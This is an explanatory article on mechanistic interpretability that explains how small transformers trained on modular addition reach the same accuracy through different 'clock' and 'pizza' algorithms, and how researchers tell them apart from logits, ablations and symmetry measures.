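# Same accuracy, different algorithm: what small trained networks show about inferring mechanism from behaviour

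## What does it mean for two networks to get the same answers in different ways?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure runs the network on examples with known answers and repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. People judge the trained network mainly by its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Accuracy measures only the answers, so two networks with the same score may reach their answers by different procedures. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks, the clearest evidence on this comes from networks small enough to analyse piece by piece. The best-studied of these do a single kind of arithmetic.

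Ordinary addition shows the difference. To work out 47 + 38, a schoolchild adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 85. Someone else could use a printed table with a row and a column for every number from 0 to 99, and find 85 where row 47 meets column 38. The two methods agree on all ten thousand sums in the table. But column addition also works on thirty-digit numbers, while the table has no cell even for 100 + 1. The methods also fail differently. A smudged cell spoils only one sum, while a child who believes that 7 + 8 is 16 will get many sums wrong.

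The two methods share an input-output function, which pairs each question with its answer, but they use different algorithms. An algorithm is roughly "an explicit, step-by-step procedure" for answering a question (*The Computational Theory of Mind*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Something physical has to carry out the procedure, such as a brain and a pencil, or a set of cogwheels. In a neural network, the circuit does this, using particular neurons, attention heads (explained below) and weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit more formally as a part of the network's computational graph, with components as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges. Where the difference between algorithm and circuit does not matter, "mechanism" covers both.

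The division goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that any information-processing system needs to be described at three levels. The University of Edinburgh course note *Marr's Levels of Analysis* explains them with his example of a cash register, where the top level is the theory of addition, the middle level is the rule of starting with the last digits and carrying, and the bottom level is the wires and transistors. Marr's top level includes slightly more than an input-output function, because it also covers the reason for computing that function. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI and places neurons and circuits at the bottom level.

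*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats the levels as linked by many-to-one maps, with many implementations corresponding to one algorithm and many algorithms to one function. Someone who knew every detail of a circuit could in principle work out the algorithm, and from the algorithm the function, but someone who knew only the function could not tell which of several algorithms produced it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this multiple realizability, a term from philosophy. Its example is choosing the option with the highest expected value, which one could do by calculating all the values or by sampling a few outcomes and averaging them. Sampling would sometimes pick a different option, though, so this example is looser than the sums above, where the answers agree exactly.

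Two networks can have different circuits and still use the same algorithm. If two neurons in a layer of a network that adds numbers are swapped, along with their connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same, and nobody would say that the network now adds in a new way. Other cases are less clear. A cash register that carries in tens and one that carries in twos use the same algorithm if described coarsely, but different algorithms if described in detail. How much detail to include is partly a choice, and some of the disagreement about real networks comes from making that choice differently.

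### Modular addition, and a network that does it

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Hours on a clock face add this way with p = 12, so eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used p = 59, so 40 + 30 = 70 leaves a remainder of 11. They reported finding two algorithms in networks trained on this task, which they called the clock and the pizza.

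Their main networks are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most have only a single layer. For the pair (40, 30), the input is two tokens, the units a transformer reads. Each number from 0 to 58 has its own token. Before training, these tokens are only labels, so nothing marks 40 as larger than 30 or as a neighbour of 41. The network replaces each token with its embedding, a list of 128 numbers that training adjusts, and adds another list that marks the token as first or second. The results are x₁ for 40 and x₂ for 30.

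Attention comes next. It moves information between positions, and since the network gives its answer at the second position, what matters is the mixture that arrives there. The network has four attention heads. Each one computes a weight for the first token and a weight for the second, m₁ and m₂, mixes x₁ and x₂ in those proportions, and passes the mixture through a matrix W of learned numbers. The network then adds the results from all four heads to what already stood at the second position:

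y = x₂ + the sum, over the four heads, of W(m₁x₁ + m₂x₂)

In ordinary attention, m₁ and m₂ depend on the tokens and add up to 1. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version with constant attention, in which both equal 1 for every input.

The list y then enters a layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in y, adds a constant and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With constant attention, the ReLU is the only step that does more than add and rescale, and a network that only adds and rescales cannot get all the sums right. The network adds weighted sums of the neurons' outputs back to y, and a last matrix turns the result into 59 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the number with the highest logit, which should be 11 for (40, 30).

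In total, such a network has about 210,000 weights. The complete addition table for p = 59 has 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries, so the network has about sixty weights per entry and could simply store the table.

Zhong and colleagues put a random 80% of the pairs into a training set, which is used to adjust the network's weights. The other 20%, about 700 pairs, formed the test set (they call it the validation set), which is used to measure the network's accuracy on sums it never trained on. Each run went through the training set 20,000 times. Most runs ended with 100% accuracy on the test set, and they discarded the rest.

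Three settings come up in nearly every experiment of this kind. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, above all the starting weights, so repeating the same training with a new seed produces a different network. Width, in the work of Zhong and colleagues, is the length of the lists of numbers that pass through the network. It is 128 by default, and the ReLU layer always has four times as many neurons. Weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero at each step, by 0.2% at their settings, so a weight that contributed nothing would halve about every 350 steps. This shrinking continues after the network gets every training example right, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes how it can then move the network from one perfect fit to another. This is one contributor to grokking, a jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted the training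 examples.

### Two senses of "the same accuracy"

Modular addition suits this question because it has few possible inputs. A researcher can run a network on all 3,481 pairs and check every answer. Ordinary addition of numbers up to ten digits long has 10²⁰ pairs, and nobody could list every English sentence.

"These two networks have the same accuracy" can mean two things. The usual meaning, which is a weak one, is that they score the same on the examples someone measured. Two networks that each score 95% on a test set of 700 pairs have each made 35 mistakes, but they may have made them on entirely different pairs, in which case they disagree on 70 answers. Even a shared score of 100% covers only the pairs in the sample. Zhao gives a small example with p = 5, in which the training set contains 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A network that has stored those three facts and a network that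 has the rule both get them all right. Given 2 + 4, the network with the rule answers 1, while the other has no stored answer to use.

On the full-size task, a network that had stored its 2,785 training pairs and guessed at random on the rest would score 100% on the training set but get only about 12 of the 696 test pairs right. This kind of network is easy to identify from its test score, partly because the test pairs are, as Zhao points out, just the missing entries of the same finite table. They are no stranger or harder than the training pairs, so a failure on them cannot be explained by a change in the kind of question.

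The other meaning is that the networks agree on every possible input. A network that scores 100% on both the training set and the test set is right on every possible input, because the two sets together make up the whole table. It has no token for a number outside the table, such as 60. Two such networks compute the same input-output function, so testing them on more sums cannot distinguish them. Their algorithms may still differ, since one could store all 3,481 answers while the other calculates them.

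A claim that two models behave identically can refer to the inputs tested or to every possible input. Barez and colleagues write that two models with identical input-output behaviour may run on radically different computations, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts. A shortcut is brittle only if it fails on some input, so "identical" here must mean identical on the inputs tested, and their warning is about testing too little. The modular addition networks raise the more awkward possibility that someone could test every input and still not know the algorithm.

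### What accuracy throws away

A network outputs 59 logits for each pair, and accuracy depends only on which is largest. Suppose that for (40, 30), where the correct answer is 11, one network gives 11 a logit of 9 and the highest wrong answer a logit of 2, while another gives them 3.1 and 3.0. Both networks are scored as correct. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong one, so it is 7 in the first network and 0.1 in the second. A softmax over just these two logits gives the correct answer a probability of 99.9% in the first network and about 52% in the second. A slight change to the weights could make the second network answer wrongly but would leave the first network's answer unchanged.

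Accuracy can also fail to reflect changes in a network that is still learning. Zhao imagines a model whose probability for the correct answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. Its accuracy could stay at zero throughout if some wrong answer remained slightly more probable.

A trained network's logits can give a clue to its algorithm. Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that were both perfect at the task, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention, and looked at the logit each gave to the correct answer for every pair of inputs. With constant attention, this logit clearly depended on the difference between the two inputs, a − b, and pairs with the same difference got roughly the same value. They saw no such pattern with ordinary attention. A difference in the size of the logits alone would not show that the algorithms differ, because doubling every number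 in the last matrix doubles all the logits and margins without changing how the network adds.

### The expectation that these cases test

The universality hypothesis holds that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trace it to Yixuan Li and colleagues in 2015 and Chris Olah and colleagues in 2020. They argue that without some such regularity there would be little hope of finding patterns that carry over from one network to the next. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on the same algorithms but represent things differently inside, from a strong form, in which the representations converge too. They judge the weak form better supported. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) objects that the hypothesis has lacked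 an operational definition, and proposes to count two networks' features as the same if a rotation of one network's coordinates lines them up with the other's.

Modular addition looks like an easy case for the universality hypothesis because the task is small, its table is fixed and the networks are nearly identical. Finding two algorithms there therefore seemed to be strong evidence against the hypothesis. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply that the supposedly different solutions are versions of a single algorithm when described more abstractly.

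## How do the clock and pizza algorithms add two numbers?

Both algorithms turn numbers into points on a circle, because positions on a circle repeat as remainders do. The clock adds the two points' angles, while the pizza averages their positions and gets the answer from the direction of the midpoint. Nanda, Chan and colleagues described the clock before Zhong and colleagues did, under the name "Fourier multiplication", in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Both procedures work as arithmetic, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that trained networks ever use the clock.

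### Placing numbers on a circle

In a circular embedding, the number a sits on a circle at the angle wa, so its coordinates are (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, or 360k/p in degrees, and the frequency k is the whole number of times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle. With p = 12 and k = 1, each step is 30°, so 1 sits at 30° and 8 at 240°, as on a clock face that starts at the right and runs anticlockwise. With k = 5, each step is 150°, so 0 and 1 are far apart. Both circles work for addition because 12 steps lead back to the start.

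A circle takes up only two dimensions, so an embedding of 128 numbers has room for several with different frequencies. Trained networks use several, but one is enough to explain the arithmetic.

### The clock: adding angles

To add 8 and 6 with p = 12, the clock algorithm adds 240° and 180°. The total is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2.

The network has only the coordinates of the two points, not their angles, so it needs the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

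cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The number 8 has coordinates (−0.5, −0.866) and 6 has (−1, 0). The first formula gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and the second gives 0.866 + 0 = 0.866. The point (0.5, 0.866) is at 60°.

The network then scores every possible answer c by comparing this point with the position of c on the same circle:

logit of c = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos(w(a+b−c))

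The answer 2 gets a logit of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.866, and 8, which is opposite 2 on the circle, gets −1. This step is easy for a network because cos wc and sin wc do not depend on the inputs, so the last matrix can store them as fixed weights.

The angle-sum formulas are harder, because they multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. Adding and rescaling cannot do that. Ordinary attention can, because it multiplies each token's embedding by a weight that itself depends on the tokens. In the main network that Nanda and colleagues took apart, which had p = 113, each head's weight on the first number was close to a half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. In simplified form:

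m₁ = ½ + g(cos wa − cos wb) and m₂ = ½ − g(cos wa − cos wb)

When attention mixes the two embeddings in these proportions, the cosine coordinate of the result is ½(cos wa + cos wb) + g(cos wa − cos wb)², where g is a constant. Expanding the square gives cos wa · cos wb, one of the products the clock algorithm uses. The sine coordinate contains sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb, which equals sin w(a+b). Both coordinates also contain unwanted terms, such as cos² wa, which later steps have to remove.

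Only two of the four heads in that network worked this way, each for one frequency. The other two heads mainly made the embeddings larger. The network used five frequencies, so its ReLU layer must have produced the products for the remaining three.

### The pizza: finding the midpoint

Constant attention can only add the two embeddings. The pizza algorithm starts from that sum or, equivalently, from half of it, which is the midpoint between the two embeddings.

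For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433), which is 0.866 from the centre at an angle of 210°, halfway between 180° and 240°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is again 60°, the position of 2.

The general formula for the midpoint comes from the identities for adding two cosines or two sines:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in the large brackets is a direction that depends only on a + b, while the factor in front depends only on a − b. The factor's absolute value is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and when the factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the circle. For 3 + 11, which also leaves a remainder of 2, half the total angle is again 210°, but the factor is −0.5, so the midpoint lies at 30°. The flip doesn't change the answer, because doubling 30° also gives 60°.

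All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The line for an answer c lies at the angle wc/2. For p = 12, the line for the answer 2 runs from 30° to 210°, and the twelve lines are 15° apart. The points closer to one line than to any other form two opposite slices of the disc, which gave the algorithm its name.

A network could find the right slice by measuring how far the midpoint reaches along each of the twelve lines, ignoring the sign. Zhong and colleagues rarely saw this. Their networks doubled the angle instead and then compared the result with the position of each answer, as in the last step of the clock. If the doubling is exact and leaves the length unchanged, the logit is:

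logit of c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock's logit multiplied by the length of the midpoint.

### Doubling an angle without multiplying

The usual formula for doubling an angle, cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t, needs squares. Zhong and colleagues point out that absolute values come close:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides agree exactly at 0°, 45° and 90°, and differ by at most about 0.17 in between. A ReLU layer can easily compute absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

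The formula gives |x| − |y| as the first coordinate of the doubled point, where (x, y) is the midpoint. Applying the same formula after turning the axes by 45° gives the second coordinate, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 8 + 6, the coordinates are 0.317 and 0.612, which put the point at 62.6° instead of the 60° that exact doubling would give. The correct answer, 2, still has the highest logit, at 0.69, compared with 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1.

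With more numbers on the circle, there is less room for error. At p = 59 the answers are only 6.1° apart, and the approximation can be off by slightly more than half that, so with a single circle of frequency 1 it would answer 2 for every pair that sums to 3. Trained networks have more neurons and use a finer approximation. In one network without attention, Zhong and colleagues traced a circle through 44 ReLU neurons, whose weighted outputs summed to something close to 8 cos(2t + 2), a doubled angle with a fixed shift.

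### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

A list of 44 neurons and their weights shows that together they double the angle, but not why. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found the reason in one-layer transformers with constant attention and p = 59.

Each neuron in these networks responds mainly to one frequency. Its input is roughly proportional to:

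cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

The angle φ is the neuron's phase, which sets the midpoint directions that make the neuron respond most. The weights from the neuron to the logits also form a wave, roughly proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so the output phase is twice the input phase. In the main network Yip and colleagues studied, a straight line with a slope of 2 fitted the phases with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

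The phases also lie at roughly even intervals round the circle. Adding up the neurons' effects on a logit is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one rectangle per neuron. Mathematicians call this numerical integration. Leaving aside the length factor, which is the same for every neuron of that frequency, the exact area is:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

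The integral runs once round the circle. Substituting θ = w(a+b)/2 + φ turns the second cosine into cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)), which equals cos 2θ · cos(w(a+b−c)) + sin 2θ · sin(w(a+b−c)). The ReLU's output is zero except where θ is between −90° and 90°. Over that range the sine part cancels, because its values for negative θ are the negatives of those for positive θ. The cosine part gives ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), since the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ is ⅔. The result contains a + b rather than half of it because the output phase is double the input phase.

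The formula |cos t| − |sin t| is a very coarse version of the same integral. Using only four phases (−45°, 0°, 45° and 90°) and replacing the ReLUs with absolute values gives exactly the two coordinates in the previous worked example.

In the main network, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5% at each of its four frequencies. Yip and colleagues then trained the same design with other seeds, for 151 networks in all. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. These 100 networks had 358 circles in total, and the errors were below 10% for 82% of the circles. The account therefore fits most runs but not all. The researchers also used the integral to prove limits on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair. These limits were 48 to 70% of the integral's size, much looser than the measured error,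 and the researchers think the gap exists because they don't fully understand how the rectangles' errors cancel.

An experiment in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that the addition depends on absolute values. A ReLU is half a straight line plus half an absolute value: ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The straight-line half contributes nothing to the integral. He, Wang and colleagues trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention on addition with p = 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value. It fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers, with x or x³, which have no part that treats x and −x alike. They also found doubled phases at roughly even intervals, as Yip and colleagues had.

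The smooth waves in these formulas are an idealisation. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons and separate input weights for a and b on addition with p = 97. Most neurons' input weights were close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. The rule for the phases still held almost exactly. Each neuron's output phase was the sum of its phases for a and b, which is the same as doubling when the two are equal. When Swaroop built networks of this size by hand, square-wave inputs gave 98.5% accuracy and cosine inputs 97.9%, so the exact shape of the wave seems to matter much less than the phases.

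### Opposite points

The clock's logit for the correct answer is always 1, but the pizza's depends on how far apart the two inputs are. These five pairs all sum to 2 when p = 12:

| Pair | Positions on the circle | Direction of midpoint | Pizza logit for 2 | Clock logit for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 30°, 30° | 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 8, 6 | 240°, 180° | 210° | 0.87 | 1 |
| 5, 9 | 150°, 270° | 210° | 0.5 | 1 |
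| 3, 11 | 90°, 330° | 30° | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4, 10 | 120°, 300° | none | 0 | 1 |

The numbers 4 and 10 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 1 and 7, which sum to 8, and of 0 and 6, which sum to 6. After averaging the points, the network cannot distinguish these pairs, and all twelve logits are zero.

The network loses the information when it adds the embeddings, so a different way of doubling the angle would not help. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric combination of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that uses only adding and rescaling must contain the factor cos(w(a−b)/2). They therefore identify the pizza algorithm by the length factor in its logits rather than by a particular arrangement of neurons.

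When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. At p = 59 the smallest possible length is about 0.03. In principle the correct answer still has the highest logit, but a small error in the doubling could give a wrong answer a higher logit.

### Using several frequencies

Networks reduce this weakness by adding the logits from several circles. Two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually closer together at another. One of Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention networks used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For 40 + 14, where the inputs differ by 26, the length factor is about 0.03 at frequency 17, 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. The circle with frequency 17 therefore contributes almost nothing, and the answer comes from the other two. Frequency 3 is weakest when the inputs differ by 10, and frequency 44 when they differ by 2.

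The clock works for opposite points, but it also benefits from several frequencies. On a single circle with p = 59, some wrong answer is always one step from the correct one, and its logit is lower by only 1 − cos 6.1°, or about 0.006. Nanda and colleagues give an example with p = 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a logit of 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two circles' logits gives it a total near 0, while the correct answer totals 2.

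The benefit is smaller for the pizza algorithm. If the frequencies 17, 3 and 44 have equal weight, the clock's margin is about 1.06 for every pair of inputs, while the pizza's margin for 40 + 14 is about 0.07.

Even using every possible frequency leaves a trace of the length factor. He and colleagues worked this out for neurons that square their input, which makes the logit contain the square of the length. It then splits into three waves:

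cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))

Summed over all frequencies, the first wave produces a peak at the correct answer, and the other two produce peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 8 + 6 with p = 23, the false peaks are at 16 and 12, but the network still outputs the correct answer, 14, because the peak there is the highest.

### Accompanying pizzas

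Zhong and colleagues also found a more specific repair. Besides its three main circles, their network had three "accompanying pizzas", each a circle with twice the frequency of a main one. Doubling the frequency doubles the angle between any two numbers, so numbers 180° apart on the main circle, the pairs it handles worst, are 360° apart on the accompanying one. That puts them at the same point, where the accompanying circle works best.

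Its midpoint is cos(w(a−b)) · (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)), where w still belongs to the main circle. This already contains the full angle w(a+b), so no doubling is necessary. The network compares the midpoint with the position of c on the main circle and reverses the sign:

accompanying logit of c = −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

For 4 + 10 with p = 12, the doubled angles are 240° and 600°, which are the same position, so their midpoint is also at 240°. Reversing the sign moves it to 60°, the position of 2, so the accompanying pizza's logit for 2 is 1, whereas the main pizza's is 0. For 1 + 1, however, the accompanying logit for the correct answer is −1, which would cancel the main pizza's logit if the two had equal weight, so the accompanying pizza has to be weaker. At 0.4 of the main pizza's strength, the combined logit for the correct answer stays between 0.4 and about 0.71 for all pairs,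 whereas the main pizza's logit alone ranges from 0 to 1.

In Zhong and colleagues' fully trained network, the accompanying circles made little difference to accuracy. The network scored 99.7% with only the three main circles, 16.7% with only the accompanying circles, and 100% with all six. Accompanying circles seem to matter more earlier in training. In another constant-attention network, removing one accompanying circle after 600 passes through the training set lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early to compensate for the weak pairs and that weight decay later shrinks them.

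Yip and colleagues found a larger effect in the logits themselves. In their main network, the clock's formula fitted the logits better than the pizza's, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though constant attention rules out the clock's way of multiplying. They then split the ReLU into an absolute-value half and a linear half. The logits from the absolute-value half followed the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock's. The linear half carried a signal at double each neuron's main frequency, with the reversed sign that an accompanying pizza requires. Across their 151 networks, the doubled frequency was the second strongest in about 84% of neurons. This second signal evens out the pizza's logits so well that they look like a clock's. It may have persisted because Yip and colleagues used a weight decay setting 200 times smaller than Zhong and colleagues did, though neither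 group tested this.

Some networks can avoid the weakness. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) treats a and b as having separate input weights, as in Swaroop's networks, and proves that if each neuron's phases for a and b are random and independent, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of ReLU neurons grows. A neuron's length factor is then |cos(w(a−b)/2 + δ)|, where δ is half the difference between its two phases. Since δ varies from neuron to neuron, some neurons respond strongly to any given pair, including opposite points. Averaged over many neurons, the factor is 2/π, or about 0.64, whatever the value of a − b. Such a network gives the clock's logits, up to a constant, without multiplying one input by the other.

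## What showed that trained networks differ, and what decides which algorithm they learn?

Zhong and colleagues began with two one-layer transformers that answered every test sum correctly. They concluded that Model A, which had constant attention, used the pizza algorithm, and that Model B, which had ordinary learned attention, used the clock algorithm. (The fourth section of their paper mistakenly swaps these labels at the start.) They then trained many more networks, with designs between these two, to see where the learned algorithm changes from one to the other.

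Both models placed the numbers 0 to 58 on almost perfect circles. The clock and pizza algorithms both start from such circles, so the researchers could not tell from the embeddings which algorithm a model used. They found the evidence in the logits and in the effects of removing parts of the embedding.

### Stripes in the logits

Model A's logit for the correct answer depended on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts, while Model B's did not, which matches the clock formula. In a grid with a row for each value of a − b and a column for each value of a + b, Model A's correct logits therefore form horizontal stripes and Model B's do not.

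The grid adds together the effects of several circles. To look at one circle at a time, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In these models, each successive pair of directions, or components, contained one circle. In a procedure they call circle isolation, the researchers kept two components of the embedding, discarded the others, and ran the rest of the network unchanged. This is an ablation, which removes or overwrites part of a network to see what depends on it.

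With a single circle, Model A answered only 32.8% of the pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The pizza algorithm would produce this pattern because it fails on pairs that are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Model B's accuracy with a single circle did not depend on a − b.

With only the first six components (three circles) kept, Model B was back at 100% accuracy, while Model A reached 91.4%, with about 300 pairs wrong. The previous section gave 99.7% for Model A's three main circles, or about ten pairs wrong. The figures seem to differ because different parts of the embedding were removed. The 91.4% was measured with everything except the six components removed. According to an appendix, the 99.7% was measured after removing the accompanying circles, which apparently left the rest of the embedding in place. If so, the faint components outside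 all of these circles are enough to correct about 290 pairs.

### How well the formulas fit

After isolating each of Model A's main circles, Zhong and colleagues compared all 205,379 logits (59 possible answers for each of 3,481 pairs) with the two formulas. Depending on the circle, the pizza formula explained 99.18% to 99.28% of the variance, while the clock formula explained 75.38% to 75.62%.

The pizza formula is the clock formula multiplied by the length of the midpoint, so the two are closely correlated. If a network's logits followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would still explain about 80% of their variance. The fact that it explained 75% of the variance in Model A's logits is therefore no sign that Model A partly used the clock algorithm.

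There is less evidence about Model B. The researchers published no such comparison for it, and its logits did not fully match the clock formula, which gives the correct answer the same logit for every pair. In Model B's isolated circles, that logit varied with a + b. The researchers suggest that the model added the angles almost without error, so that all pairs with the same sum arrived at the same point, but that the last step, which scores the possible answers, became unreliable without the other circles. They did not test this. They call Model B a clock because of the missing stripes, the asymmetry described next, and its similarity to a network that Nanda and colleagues had already analysed.

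### Gradient symmetricity

Inspecting grids by eye is too slow for hundreds of networks, so the researchers devised two measures that a program can calculate.

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to each of the two inputs. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding gives the rate at which the logit changes as each coordinate of the embedding changes. For a pair (a, b) and a possible answer c, the researchers calculated the gradients of c's logit with respect to the embeddings of a and b. They then took the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The network's score is the average similarity over 100 randomly chosen triples (a, b, c).

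The pizza algorithm scores 1 because it adds the two embeddings first, so moving a's point slightly changes the sum exactly as much as moving b's point in the same way. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of one input by those of the other, so the effect of moving a's point depends on where b is. The gradient of the clock formula points at the angle w(c − b) for a's embedding and w(c − a) for b's, so the cosine similarity of the two gradients is cos(w(a − b)). With p = 12 and frequency 1, this is cos 60°, or 0.5, for 8 and 6. It is −1 for two opposite numbers and averages 0 over all pairs.

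Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model B's score was far below the pizza's but well above the zero that the clock formula gives. This score rules out a computation that uses only the sum of the two embeddings, but it doesn't show that Model B computed only the clock formula.

A high score is evidence against the clock algorithm, but it does not show that the network uses the pizza algorithm. With constant attention, the network adds the two embeddings before doing anything else with them, so their gradients match no matter what the later layers do with the sum, even if they look up the answer in a stored table. The only asymmetry comes from the extra copy of the second embedding, x₂, that skips attention. Unless the output depends heavily on that copy, any network with Model A's design will score close to 1.

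### Distance irrelevance

The other measure, distance irrelevance, puts a number on the stripes. For each possible difference between the inputs, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the correct logits over the 59 pairs with that difference. They averaged these standard deviations and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs:

q = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

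The score is 0 for perfect stripes, because pairs with the same difference then have the same logit. A score near 1 means that knowing the difference barely helps to predict the logit. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. This means that a − b accounts for at most 97% of the variance in Model A's correct logits and at most 28% in Model B's.

When the two measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues rely on distance irrelevance to identify a pizza, and use gradient symmetricity only to rule out a clock when the gradients match. Low distance irrelevance is fairly specific evidence for a pizza, since the pizza's formula explains why the logits should depend on a − b. High distance irrelevance is weaker evidence for a clock, because it shows only that this dependence is absent. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that had no attention and placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding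 them, and these had very high distance irrelevance. These networks could not have used attention to multiply, so a high score does not identify the clock that Nanda and colleagues described. Yip and colleagues' main network also suggests this, since its attention was constant but its logits were close to the clock's.

The measure also does not reflect the size of the variation. In a perfect clock, every correct logit would be equal, so q would be zero divided by zero. For a network close to that ideal, q describes only how the remaining noise is distributed.

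The cutoff between low and high is also a choice. The published paper gives 0 to 0.4 as typical for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks, another version of the paper puts the cutoff at 0.5, and the researchers used 0.6 to map the border between the algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found that neither measure always separates networks with constant attention from networks with learned attention.

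### Blending constant and learned attention

To get from Model A to Model B in small steps, Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting called the attention rate, α. It blends the weight m that ordinary attention would give a token with the constant weight 1:

new weight = αm + (1 − α)

Suppose ordinary attention gives the two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3. At a rate of 0.5 the weights become 0.85 and 0.65, and at 0.1 they become 0.97 and 0.93. The gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0.04. At a rate of 0 both weights are 1 for every input, as in Model A.

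The clock algorithm relies on attention weights that vary with the input. Some of this variation remains whenever the rate is above 0, and larger weights elsewhere in the network could amplify it. The network could therefore in principle carry out either algorithm at a middling rate, so a switch from pizza to clock there reflects which one training tends to find. Weight decay may play a part because it works against large weights, but the researchers used the same weight decay throughout.

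They ran three sets of experiments, and each run drew its attention rate at random between 0 and 1:

- One-layer transformers with a width of 128.
- One-layer transformers with a random width between 32 and 512, drawn so that each doubling of the width was equally likely.
- Transformers with two, three or four layers and a width of 128.

The main plots include only networks with 100% test accuracy and circular embeddings. The embedding requirement excluded most of the networks.

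Most of the remaining one-layer networks had either low gradient symmetricity, the sign of a clock, or low distance irrelevance, the sign of a pizza. At a width of 128, pizzas dominated at low attention rates and clocks at high ones. The researchers call this change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. Accuracy is the same on both sides of the transition, so it can't be detected from test scores alone.

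The attention rate at which clocks take over from pizzas is higher in wider networks. When attention rate is plotted against width, the researchers describe the border between the two algorithms as almost linear. Widening a network while keeping the attention rate fixed can therefore change the algorithm it learns from clock to pizza.

The researchers drew the border with logistic regression, which in its basic form finds the straight line that best separates two groups of points. They drew it twice, once splitting the networks at a gradient symmetricity of 98% and once at a distance irrelevance of 0.6. Logistic regression of this kind draws a straight line even if the true border is curved, so the claim that the border is nearly straight depends on how the individual runs lie around the line. Each run had its own attention rate, so the experiments do not measure how often two seeds at identical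 settings lead to different algorithms.

### Why width should matter

Zhong and colleagues explain the border by the relative strength of attention and the linear layers, which multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. At a high attention rate, attention has more influence on the result, which favours the clock. Widening the network makes the linear layers more capable because they work on longer lists, but it helps attention less because each head still produces only one weight for each token. So a wider network needs a higher attention rate to learn the clock.

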